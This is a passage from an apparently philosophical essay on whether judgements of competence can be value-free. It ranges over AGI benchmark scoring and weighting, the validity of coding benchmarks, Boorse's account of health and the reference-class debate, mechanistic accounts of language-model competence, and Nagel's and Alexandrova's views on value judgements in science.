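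A benchmark can also reinforce its own categories. If a system sorts photographs into men and women by conventional appearance, people may dress more conventionally so that it classifies them correctly. The categories will then seem to fit the population better than before. The measurement helps to produce the pattern that appears to confirm it, as in the British schools that gave less academic teaching to children with low scores.

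### Ten abilities and one score

SuperGLUE covered only language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, and its definition remains in dispute. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose that an AGI should match or exceed a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities based on the same kind of statistical analysis that produced g. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

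| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives totals only for these two models. Much stronger systems have since appeared, but the scores are still useful for examining the method.

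Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a machine's motors or sensors. Their ten abilities don't include moral judgement or a separate category for understanding other people. They put theory of mind under reasoning, and recognising emotions in faces under visual processing. The example questions are in English, and one is about who is president of the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues provide no central marking scheme for borderline answers. They expect different people to produce their own estimates, and leave readers to decide whether the marking seems reasonable.

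Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they weighted the categories equally to favour breadth. But how much each ability counts depends on how they divided the categories. Memory has three categories and therefore 30 points, while deduction, induction, planning and theory of mind share the 10 points for reasoning. General knowledge and speed are worth 10 points each, but general knowledge has five parts and speed has ten, so knowing history counts as much as two kinds of reaction time combined.

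We can recalculate the totals from the published scores by changing one rule at a time:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities count equally (the published rule) | 27% | 57% |
| The three kinds of memory merge into one, and the resulting eight abilities count equally | 29% | 65% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double | 35% | 66% |
| The three kinds of memory count double | 25% | 50% |
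| Only the lowest score counts | 0% | 0% |

None of these rules, nor any other set of weights, could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scored at least as well on every ability. The conclusion that GPT-5 was the more capable model therefore doesn't depend on the weights, although the claim that it was 57 per cent of the way to AGI depends on them heavily.

The last row of the table comes from Hendrycks and colleagues' own comparison of a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance. A total score, however, lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing its scores for the separate abilities alongside the total. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. Someone who has the separate scores can apply whatever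 weights suit the job, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decisions to others.

The framework is meant to describe a well-educated adult, but a score of 100 per cent requires mastery of everything on its list. A deaf mathematician would lose points for auditory processing, which includes recognising speech and judging music, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Knowing that an AI system cannot hear may be useful, but it is not obviously a reason to call the system less intelligent.

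*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several other definitions of AGI, which leave out different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which gives no credit for unpaid work such as raising one's own children. A test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asks a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee. A group led by Meredith Morris set out to provide a neutral common language, but went on to argue that the tasks should reflect more than economic value. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard excluding physical tasks as a value judgement too, because it ranks mental work above manual work. That seems too strong as a criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues, who can study the mind without valuing manual work less. It is more persuasive if governments or investors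 treat a high score as proof that a machine can do whatever people can do.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but he did not define AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that AGI requires self-learning, collaboration and the ability to build software tools. Forrester thinks that Astra meets these criteria, although what it learns "dies with the run". Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a model that kept nothing between sessions would lose points for long-term memory and could not reach 100 per cent. The two groups could agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Forrester wants its clients to start planning for AGI, and a low threshold suits that purpose. That is a reason to examine the threshold closely, but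 it does not show that Forrester set it in the wrong place.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether models are intelligent at all. They found that models which did better on earlier ARC-AGI tests were not necessarily the ones that users preferred on LMArena, a site where people compare answers. They propose measuring generality instead. In its simplest form, this is a model's average performance over a range of tasks:

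generality = the sum, over all tasks, of (probability of the task × performance on it)

One illustration is an engineer who designs robots to play handball, badminton and polo, and who cares about generality. The engineer tries to do well across all three sports, without assuming that a hidden "athletic intelligence" lies behind them. But the probabilities in the formula work as weights, and the formula doesn't determine whether polo should count as much as handball. Researchers could set the probabilities by counting how often people ask for each kind of task, which would be a factual matter. A request to check a drug dose would then count for very little if it were rare, even though a mistake could kill someone.

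### What surveys of benchmarks have found

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines nine benchmarks for AI systems that write software, taken from the reports that accompanied leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of October 2026. For two benchmarks, the designers stated explicitly what the benchmark was meant to measure. For six others, one of the researchers had to infer this from how the designers described the tasks. The remaining benchmark had too little documentation for the researchers to identify what it was meant to measure.

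Seven of these eight benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the system's solution meets the criteria for acceptance. Berndt and colleagues warn that passing tests does not show that a system can understand what a client needs, plan a large program, review someone else's code or maintain an existing system. They add that people with different values may disagree about the quality of the same code, even if they share a theory of what code quality is. A shop that needs a web page for a one-week sale may accept code that an airline would refuse to maintain for 20 years. One of the benchmarks, FrontierCode, has the maintainers of each software project set the criteria, which include following the project's conventions. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

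The eighth benchmark, Vibe Code Bench, shows how much a pass mark can matter. Models build web applications, and another AI system tests each application on a series of workflows, such as creating an account. A workflow passes if at least 90 per cent of its steps succeed. An application that completed 89 per cent of the steps in every workflow would therefore score zero, while one that completed every step in half of the workflows and none in the others would score 50 per cent. If the designers had counted successful steps instead, the first application would have scored 89 per cent and the second 50. The strict rule is defensible, because a customer who cannot finish a purchase may not care how many steps worked, but it favours doing a few things completely over doing everything nearly right.

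Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, offer a more detailed way to describe benchmarks of office work. They record what kind of work a task represents, the test conditions, what the worker must hand over, and which parts of this the score checks. In one task from the APEX-SWE benchmark, a model has to write a script that uploads a file of users to online storage. The six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three bad scripts. One uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled all the email addresses. All three passed every test until the researchers added a single check against the original file, which they all failed.

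They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, a model could alter information that it should have preserved and still pass. This is strong evidence that passing those tasks does not establish careful work, but it does not show how often models falsify the data.

Hua and colleagues also looked at one task from each of two other benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro is supposed to test whether a model can reason from documents, and in the task they examined, the model has to make an inflation-adjusted comparison of American defence spending. The score depends only on the final number, so a model that had memorised the answer in training would get full marks. In the task from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, the model has to produce a form for assessing the risk of awarding a federal grant. Experts judge the form, but nobody tests whether the model could handle the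 approvals and record-keeping that a real grants office would need.

According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, Abeba Birhane and her colleagues similarly coded highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences for values. The most frequently mentioned priorities included performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Birhane's group argued that such priorities look purely technical but tend to support the centralisation of power. Counting mentions of efficiency cannot establish this without further evidence about who gains from the research, such as whether the favoured methods need computers that only large companies can afford.

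Even a sound benchmark may be a poor guide to a particular job. Suppose two models tie on an index that averages many benchmarks, but one does much better when a company has both write its reports and grades the results by hand. The index could still be right, because the two measures contain different tasks and people who grade by hand may notice faults that automatic scoring misses. A good report also has to pick out the important findings, which depend partly on what the readers want to know, so another employer might grade the same reports differently. The company would probably learn more about which model to choose from its own trial than from the index.

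### Whether the description can be value-free

A description shows what a benchmark rewards, but it may not show why. APEX-SWE's designers probably did not believe that invented users were as good as real ones. They more likely overlooked the check or thought the existing tests were enough. SuperGLUE's designers may have chosen tasks that were easy to obtain, and someone who weights ten abilities equally may have had no reason to prefer other weights. To learn whether a choice reflects a conviction, we need other evidence, such as HELM's published explanations.

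Finding a value in a benchmark does not show that the value is mistaken. A benchmark for reading medical scans might penalise a missed cancer ten times as heavily as a false alarm. That penalty reflects a judgement about which error is worse, and most patients would presumably agree with it. A radiologist who thinks the ratio is too high would have to argue about the harm that false alarms do, because pointing out that the weights contain a value would not help.

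The people who write the description make choices too. Two of Hua's team separately described the three sample tasks under four headings, which gave 12 entries to compare. They agreed fully on seven and partly on the other five. After the team clarified its definitions, a third author agreed fully with the final version on ten of the 12. This suggests that different people, at least on the same team, can apply the headings in much the same way, but it does not show that these are the right headings. Someone worried about unemployment might have recorded whose jobs each benchmark imitates, and someone worried about the climate might have recorded how much electricity the systems used.

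Listing what a benchmark leaves out is harder, because every benchmark leaves out almost everything, and calling an omission a gap requires some idea of what ought to be there. Hua and colleagues sensibly call an omission an evaluation gap only if the task's own materials or the benchmark's own claims require the missing check. The instructions for the upload task said to upload the file, so not comparing the rows is a gap. Hua and colleagues inferred the need for approvals in a grants office from how such offices work, so they treat the missing approvals as a limit on what anyone may conclude from the score.

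This rule lets a researcher find fault with a benchmark by its own standard, as Weber's statistician counted errors by whatever method the group considered correct. The researcher doesn't have to think uploading the file was worthwhile. The findings can also be neutral even if values guided the choice of headings, because Weber allowed scientists to choose their subject for its relevance to values. Arithmetic settles whether GPT-5's total falls from 57 to 50 per cent when memory counts double, even if someone asked only because they care about memory.

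Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, is more sceptical. Johnson wants evaluations to reveal AI systems' values without prescribing any, but denies that they can be neutral observations, because instruments help to create what they measure. In 2022, for example, Google's LaMDA model gave different answers to a question about family when the wording changed between "important", "not important" and "unimportant". This is a good reason to try several wordings and report how much the answers vary. But an instrument can affect a result without anyone making a value judgement about it. A cold thermometer slightly cools the water it measures, and physicists can correct for this without deciding how warm the water should be.

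One of Johnson's own results is a good example of neutral description. Johnson compared a model's answers with those people in different countries had given to the World Values Survey. On the question of objecting to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Readers with opposite views about homosexuality could both accept that finding.

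It is harder to stay neutral when the description itself needs a thick word. Suppose a researcher wants to report how many of a benchmark's questions are offensive. The researcher could count the questions that the designers labelled offensive without taking a view on what is offensive, but would miss any that the designers failed to notice. A survey could establish how many people in a given country take offence at each question. If the researcher instead decides which questions deserve the label, the count will depend partly on the researcher's own values.

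## Whether facts about minds can fix the standard of competence

A researcher who decides which questions are offensive has to supply a standard for what ought to offend people. Judging competence would be easier if facts about a mind settled what counts as success for it. Philosophers have looked for such facts in the biological functions of the mind's parts, the mechanism behind its performance, and what the person is trying to do.

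### Health as normal function

A doctor can discover that a patient's kidneys are failing without asking what anybody values. The philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argued that all judgements of disease are factual in this way. His definition has four steps:

- A reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, such as members of one species who share a sex and an age group.
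- The normal function of a part is what it typically contributes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
- An organism is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
- A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency.

The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a beating sound, because pumping is what typically keeps animals alive. Boorse thinks this definition fits medical usage better than any definition based on what people want. Doctors call short-sightedness a disease even in a man who is glad that it keeps him out of the infantry, but they don't call shortness a disease, although it may make someone unhappier than a mild allergy would.

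Boorse discussed only physical medicine in that paper, but he applied the account to mental health elsewhere. On this view, a woman's memory works normally if it is about as efficient as is typical for women her age, whether or not anyone cares how much she remembers.

Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of mental disorder, gives values a larger but separate role. He defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is the failure of an internal mechanism to do what natural selection designed it to do, and science can discover such failures. Whether a dysfunction is harmful depends on the values of the person's society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, philosophers likewise tend to see disease as involving both empirical judgements about the body and normative judgements about behaviour or well-being.

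An inherited fault that made it impossible to learn to read would harm nobody in a society without writing, so on Wakefield's analysis it would be a dysfunction there but not a disorder. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* reports the complaint that this makes disorder depend implausibly on a society's values. But the complaint concerns only the harm requirement, and a value-free science of the mind could rely on the concept of dysfunction alone.

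### Choosing the goals and the reference class

Boorse admits that facts do not fully determine an organism's highest goals. Most behaviour helps the individual, its genes and its species at once, and a geneticist may care about a different goal from an ecologist. He takes his own choice of goals, survival and reproduction, from physiology textbooks. He says that whichever goal a biologist chooses, what contributes to it is an empirical matter. He also accepts that the cut-off between normal and abnormal efficiency is set by convention.

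These goals do not suit every psychological competence. The second doctor might argue that a patient's mind is failing at its biological function when she refuses a life-saving operation. By the same reasoning, the mind of a healthy woman who decides never to have children would be failing too. Boorse can avoid both conclusions, because a function is what a part typically contributes, not what it does on one occasion. But then we cannot use the function of decision-making to show that either woman has decided badly.

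Elselijn Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objects to Boorse's choice of reference class. If we compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, their damaged livers would count as normal. Boorse cannot exclude this comparison by calling heavy drinkers unhealthy, since the reference class is supposed to determine who is healthy. He says a proper class is natural and has a uniform design. Kingma replies that people with Down's syndrome also form a natural group with much in common, and that the features they share are as genetic as those men share.

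Kingma's most troubling example is homosexuality. Boorse classifies it as a disease because it interferes with reproduction, though he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. Kingma imagines a theory identical to Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Under this theory, gay men count as healthy because the comparison is with other gay men. She argues that no empirical fact favours one theory over the other, so the choice between them is evaluative.

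Boorse has answered a similar objection about goals by saying that choosing wood over concrete for a house is an evaluative choice, but the concepts of wood and concrete remain neutral. Kingma accepts this. She grants that once someone has fixed the reference classes, whether a person is healthy by that definition is a factual question. But she objects that we cannot then use the definition to find out whether homosexuality is a disease, because the choice of classes already determines the answer.

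Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, defends Boorse with two arguments. The first is that scientists and philosophers often choose between theories by simplicity and fit with clear cases, neither of which is a moral value. The second is that a disputed condition can never define a reference class. To find out whether short-sightedness is a disease, for example, we have to compare short-sighted people with people who see well, not only with each other. Species and sex can define reference classes because it makes little sense to ask whether being human or female is unhealthy. Werkhoven admits that age is less clear.

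Age is also where doctors have actually had to choose. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, examines how they diagnose osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. The usual definition compares an old woman's bone density with the average for young women, and she has osteoporosis if hers is at least 2.5 standard deviations lower. Suppose that young women average 1.00 grams per square centimetre with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that women of 80 average 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.12. For an 80-year-old with a density of 0.73, the two comparisons give:

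- with young women: (0.73 − 1.00) ÷ 0.10 = −2.7, which is osteoporosis
- with women of her own age: (0.73 − 0.76) ÷ 0.12 = −0.25, which is ordinary

Doctors use young women as the comparison for old men too. Binney finds that they chose this class because it helps to predict broken bones, and because they thought people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis. Boorse has suggested that old age may not be a separate stage in the human design, in which case young adults would be the right comparison after all. But he recognises that this would turn the menopause into a disease. A later paper, *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024), argues that doctors also adjust the classes they use for children's bones in the light of what they already know about disease.

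Osteoporosis shows that doctors choose reference classes for practical reasons, but it does not follow that every such choice is a moral one. *Health as a Secondary Property* concedes that Boorse has no objective justification for his classes and still denies that disease is value-laden. That position seems right about many cases. For example, the choice between grouping people by single years of age and by decades probably doesn't depend on anyone's values. The position is less convincing about homosexuality, because it is hard to imagine anyone choosing the reference class without considering whether homosexuality would then count as a disease.

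The same difficulty arises for memory. An 80-year-old may remember a list of words as well as most people her age but worse than nearly all 25-year-olds. A doctor can't tell from either comparison whether she can decide about an operation. Under the Mental Capacity Act, she must retain the relevant information long enough to use it, regardless of how much other people would retain.

Judging social competence also requires choosing a social environment, because how well someone understands others depends on who the others are. Hausman (2014), who proposes friendly amendments to Boorse's theory, measures how well a part functions in a "benchmark environment". A biologist could use the most common social environment as the benchmark. The benchmark would then be a matter of fact, but autistic people's apparent competence would depend on how many of them there are.

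### Abilities that did not evolve

Reading and arithmetic are too recent for natural selection to have produced a mechanism for them. Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, use such abilities to argue against Wakefield's definition of disorder. They call them exaptations, by-products of evolution that have since acquired other uses. Feathers, for example, may first have kept birds warm and later helped them survive by flying, but arithmetic and music have probably never made much difference to how many descendants people leave. Neurologists nevertheless recognise acalculia, an impaired ability to calculate, as a disorder. If no mechanism evolved for calculating, Wakefield's definition seems to exclude acalculia.

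Wakefield could extend his definition of disorder to cover uses that a mechanism acquired later. Lilienfeld and Marino reply that it would then cover too much. Religious belief is probably a by-product of evolution too, so an atheist whose neighbours persecuted him would count as disordered, because he would have a dysfunction and suffer harm.

A better reply is that calculation relies on brain systems that evolved, such as those for handling sequences. Lilienfeld and Marino reject this because those systems did not evolve to calculate. But a stroke that destroys someone's ability to do arithmetic may also stop the underlying system from doing what it evolved to do, which would be a dysfunction in Wakefield's sense. The reply also separates a child who cannot distinguish speech sounds, and therefore struggles to read, from an adult who reads badly because nobody taught him. However, it requires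 evidence that an older ability has failed. Poor reading alone is not enough, because researchers still disagree about whether children with dyslexia have anything wrong with their brains.

Even if this reply succeeds, it explains only why some people cannot read, not how well someone must read to be competent. Someone whose evolved mechanisms all work may read well enough to understand road signs but not contracts, and natural selection did not favour either ability.

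The Linda problem shows more clearly that healthy thinking can be incorrect. Most of the undergraduates broke the conjunction rule. If that is typical of human beings, their minds were working normally by Boorse's definition, but the rule is still correct. Boorse can accept this because he was defining health, not good reasoning. His account sets a minimum level for abilities like seeing, hearing and remembering, where a poor result often means that some part has stopped working normally.

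We also cannot infer from a thing's function how anyone ought to behave. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), David Papineau remarks that evolution has arguably designed his knuckles for hitting people, but that it does not follow that he ought to hit anyone.

### The mechanism behind the performance

Chomsky's descriptive use of "competence" suggests another way to avoid values. On this view, a competence is the inner capacity that best explains a performance, including its failures, whether or not anyone admires that capacity. A psychologist could look for such capacities in children, crows or computers.

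Defenders of this approach say the main danger is mistaking the human way of doing something for the only way. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for this kind of bias in comparisons between species. It combines a definition of a mental ability modelled on humans with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. For example, someone might deny that apes understand one another because apes never reason step by step about what another ape believes, even though people seldom reason that way either when they step aside for a stranger in a corridor.

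*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a language model's failure on a test always shows a lack of competence. Similarly, an animal that recognises itself in a mirror may not touch a mark on its face because it does not care about the mark. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked language models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also checked directly which one the models treated as more probable. The direct check often gave better results, so some models seem to have tracked the grammar without being able to answer a question about it.

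Unequal test conditions can have a similar effect. One team found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other mistake "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it succeeds by a different process from ours. They would call a model competent at addition if it used a procedure that no person uses but that works for any sum. A model that looked up memorised answers would not be competent, because it could not handle a new sum.

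They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since we know those best. But they use these abilities to guide the search, not as requirements a model must meet. Whether a model has a given ability is then an empirical question, and the answer may lead researchers to revise their idea of the ability. After enough revisions, the categories that best explain machines may no longer match those that best explain people.

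Correcting these biases requires no value beyond accuracy. A researcher who disliked language models would have the same reason as an enthusiast to give them the practice that people received, because otherwise the experiment cannot show what caused the difference in performance. Non-epistemic values may affect which mistake a person fears more. A company that wants to replace its accountants should worry about overrating a model, and someone worried about machines that hide their abilities should worry about underrating one, but both want the same estimate to be accurate.

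### Which mechanism deserves the name

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's capacity to meet a "normative standard" of success under ideal conditions. The mechanism explains how the system meets this standard but does not determine what the standard is.

Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small neural networks on modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A network first memorised the answers to its training examples. It then formed a general procedure, but for a while it contained both mechanisms, and the memorised answers interfered with new sums until further training removed them. We call the general procedure its competence, and the memorised answers an obstacle, because we want correct answers to new sums. If we had wanted a record of the training examples, we would have described them the other way round. Arithmetic supplies the standard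 here, so it is value-free, but nobody could have identified it by examining the network alone.

Looking inside a system is more useful for deciding which obstacles to set aside. Taylor Webb and colleagues gave models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ). The models did well, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled puzzles also required counting, which those models did badly without extra software. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the model that produce success in ordinary cases. If it comes from other parts, it does not count against the ability. Researchers can investigate which parts cause the failure without preferring either answer.

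Facts about minds cannot settle every condition under which competence should be judged. Some AI models answer a hard question wrongly when they have little time to compute and correctly when they have more, just as a student may need pen and paper for a long sum. But with unlimited time, even a crude system could find many answers by trying every possibility. Someone has to decide how much time is reasonable, and a flight instructor would allow less than a mathematics teacher would.

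Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, are much stricter about how similar the mechanisms must be. They examine Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers see it as a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that Centaur was trained to match people's answers, so the match is weak evidence of a human-like process. Other language models, given information only about one of the tasks, predicted choices in it about as well. Da Pelo and colleagues call it an "ascription fallacy" to credit a machine with the competence that explains human behaviour just because it gives the same answers.

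This conflicts less with Millière and Rathkopf than it seems to. Engineers who want to know whether a machine can do a job need to know how widely its method works. Psychologists who want a model of the human mind also need the method to resemble ours. An aeroplane, for example, flies very well but explains little about how birds fly. Both groups use "competence" reasonably, and the choice between their uses depends on what one wants to explain, not on any moral or political view.

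Some philosophers think that norms enter even earlier, when we say what a mechanism represents. On their view, we cannot decide whether someone thinks that fish sleep without judging how good or rational the person is. Rey (2007) describes and opposes this view in *Resisting normativism in psychology*. If the view is right, a psychologist cannot describe a belief, let alone a competence, in purely neutral terms. But if the judgement concerns only rationality, the value involved is probably epistemic, and the description could still be value-free in the sense that matters here.

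Moral competence is a harder case. Two models might judge thousands of new situations consistently, one by responding to how much people suffer and the other by responding to whether anybody disobeyed an authority. Both mechanisms would be general and flexible, and each would fully explain its model's answers. Calling only the first model morally competent requires a view about what matters morally, and further study of the mechanisms will not supply one. The mechanistic approach works best for abilities such as grammar and arithmetic, where people already agree on what success is and disagree about why a system failed.

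### What the agent is trying to do

If a chess player wants to win, an assessor can judge her by that aim and need not supply another standard. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. His account distinguishes a person's skill from her shape and her situation. A good driver keeps her skill while she is asleep, but she is in no shape to drive, and even when she is awake she may fail if her situation is bad, such as on an icy road. To assess her skill, we ask how reliably she would get where she was trying to go if she were awake and the road were dry. We can answer that without approving of the journey, even if she is driving away from a robbery.

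The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the related point that some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for being good. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, but nothing about being a pebble makes one pebble better than another. A good pickpocket takes wallets without the owners noticing, though this skill does not make him a good man or benefit the owners. Calling him a good pickpocket describes how well he meets the standard for pickpockets and gives nobody a reason to want more of them, so it is easy in this case to separate description from praise, as Hare does.

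Papineau treats reasoning in a similar way. He thinks truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car, and that people ought to reason in ways that lead to it only if truth matters morally or they happen to want it. He imagines an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer because the truth might upset him, and sees nothing obviously improper in this. On Sosa's account, the man may be fully competent to estimate the risk, and his cheerful belief is poor evidence of his ability because he was not trying to get the answer right.

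It isn't always clear what someone is trying to do. The student who took the Linda problem as a request for an opinion may have succeeded at giving one. An experimenter can reduce the doubt by giving clearer instructions or offering a prize. It is uncertain whether a language model has any aims of its own, or whether the only aims are those of the people who trained it and the person using it. The trainers and the user can want different things, and the model may serve one well and the other badly.

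Thomson's kinds can be unclear too. People agree about what pickpockets do, so they can recognise a good one, but they agree much less about what a good parent does. Similarly, knowing that the patient belongs to the kind "decision-maker" doesn't resolve the two doctors' dispute about what deciding well involves.

Aims also conflict. Suppose the patient in the hospital wants to see her granddaughter marry next summer and also wants never to live in a nursing home. With the operation, she has a 90 per cent chance of being alive for the wedding and a 60 per cent chance of needing a nursing home. Without it, the figures are 10 and 5 per cent. If she has always cared more about the wedding, an assessor can point out that refusing the operation does not fit her priorities. But she may never have had to compare the two before, and may only now be deciding which matters more. If so, the assessor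 has no earlier ranking against which to judge whether she has decided well or badly.

Sosa's account fits best when people take up an activity with a fairly definite goal, such as chess, driving or writing a program that uploads a file. It also fits the patient who longed for the melon but could not eat it. It fits less well when the aim itself seems to be the problem, as it may be in some people with anorexia. A person who reliably achieves a disordered aim has a competence in Sosa's sense, even though exercising it could kill her.

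A defender could appeal instead to the aims a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Correcting her factual mistakes requires only epistemic values. But some people would keep the same aims after every correction, and we would then need another reason to discount those aims as disordered.

Wakefield's idea of dysfunction does not seem to provide a standard of competence that is free of values. An assessor could use it to discount any aim that a failed mechanism had produced. But suppose a brain tumour makes a selfish man generous, and he begins to spend his weekends visiting lonely neighbours. His new aim comes from a dysfunction, but few people would call it a bad aim or say that he had become worse at running his life. On Wakefield's own analysis, a dysfunction is a disorder only if it does harm, and whether the man's generosity harms him is a question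 about values.

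## Whether a standard can be used without being endorsed

If facts about minds cannot always supply a standard of competence, some standards must come from values. An assessor might still be able to use such a standard without sharing those values. A dog show judge, for example, can measure a poodle against the breed standard even if he thinks the haircut is absurd. Ernest Nagel thought social scientists could use moral and political standards in the same way.

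### Characterizing and appraising

Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, uses anaemia as an example. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal, so it is less able to keep its temperature steady. A biologist who calls an animal anaemic compares it with a standard, which takes some judgement because the normal number of cells varies with age and altitude. Nagel calls this a characterizing judgement, and he calls the judgement that anaemia is undesirable an appraising one. The biologist can characterize the animal as anaemic without appraising its condition, but cannot consistently deplore its anaemia without being able to say, independently, that it is anaemic.

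Nagel was answering Leo Strauss, who had argued that nobody could describe a concentration camp truthfully without speaking of cruelty. Nagel admits that "cruel" normally expresses disapproval, but points out that physicists also disapprove when they call a chronometer inaccurate. He thinks that in both cases we can separate the features of the thing from the speaker's opinion of them. Doing so may take clumsy sentences, and people often overlook values that they hold themselves, but Nagel regards these as practical difficulties that do not show a neutral social science is impossible.

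Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), suggests that a follower of Nagel would state findings as conditionals. For the patient who refuses her operation, these might be:

- If competence means being able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice, she is competent.
- If competence also requires giving one's own survival a certain minimum weight, she is not competent.

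Both doctors could accept both statements. The conditional form therefore separates what they agree about from what they dispute, though the hospital still has to decide whether to operate.

When a doctor says that a patient is competent if a given definition is correct, this has to mean simply that the patient has the abilities the definition lists. In elementary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so on that reading a doctor who rejected the definition would have to accept the statement whatever verdict it gave. Once the statement is only about the listed abilities, the word "competence" adds nothing to it, just as "intelligence" adds nothing when a psychologist reports only g.

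### What makes a claim mixed

Alexandrova wants scientists to keep using words like "well-being" and "health". She defines a mixed claim as an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation, where the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test it, psychologists have to decide whether well-being consists in pleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well. The claim is mixed whether they make this choice themselves or inherit it from the founders of their research programme.

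A verdict on a single patient is not a statistical relation, but Alexandrova allows that measures and theories can be mixed too. A closer fit to her definition would be the claim that depressed patients lack the capacity to decide more often than other patients. She distinguishes the value judgement inside such a claim from six other ways in which values enter science:

| Role of values | Example from a study of depression and capacity |
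|---|---|
| Reasons to do science at all | People think that understanding the mind is worthwhile. |
| Choice of topic | A charity pays for the study because it cares about depressed patients. |
| Ethical limits on method | The researchers interview only patients who agree to take part. |
| Choice between theories that fit the evidence equally well | The researchers prefer the theory that carries less stigma. |
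| Amount of evidence required | They ask for more evidence because a mistake could cost patients the right to refuse treatment. |
| Wishful thinking and fraud | Someone discards the interviews that spoil the result. |

The examples are invented. If we removed all six influences, the researchers would still need a definition of capacity, and that definition might include a view about the worth of survival.

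Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, doubts that mixed claims are special. A psychologist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has chosen to study life satisfaction instead of happiness, so the value judgement behind the definition works like any other choice of topic. Alexandrova points out that one can choose well-being as a topic for moral reasons and then define it neutrally. Peters replies that this shows only that some choices of topic do not produce mixed claims, not that the values behind mixed claims do more than determine the topic.

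Peters is right as long as researchers report their results as findings about the specific ability they measured. If they study memory in depressed patients and then report that these patients are less competent, they have also taken a view about how much memory matters to deciding well.

### Three ways to choose the definition

The conditional form leaves open which definition should follow the "if". Alexandrova considers three answers on Nagel's behalf and rejects them all.

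Scientists could use whatever definition the community under study accepts. Alexandrova objects that people disagree even within one community, and that any way of settling their disagreement is itself normative. Suppose that psychologists designing a test of social competence ask 980 non-autistic people and 20 autistic people whether a blunt answer is a social failure, and that 70 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second say yes. If every person counts equally, 69 per cent regard a blunt answer as a failure. If the two groups count equally, the figure is 45 per cent. Whether the majority regards a blunt answer as a failure therefore depends on the weighting, which someone has to choose.

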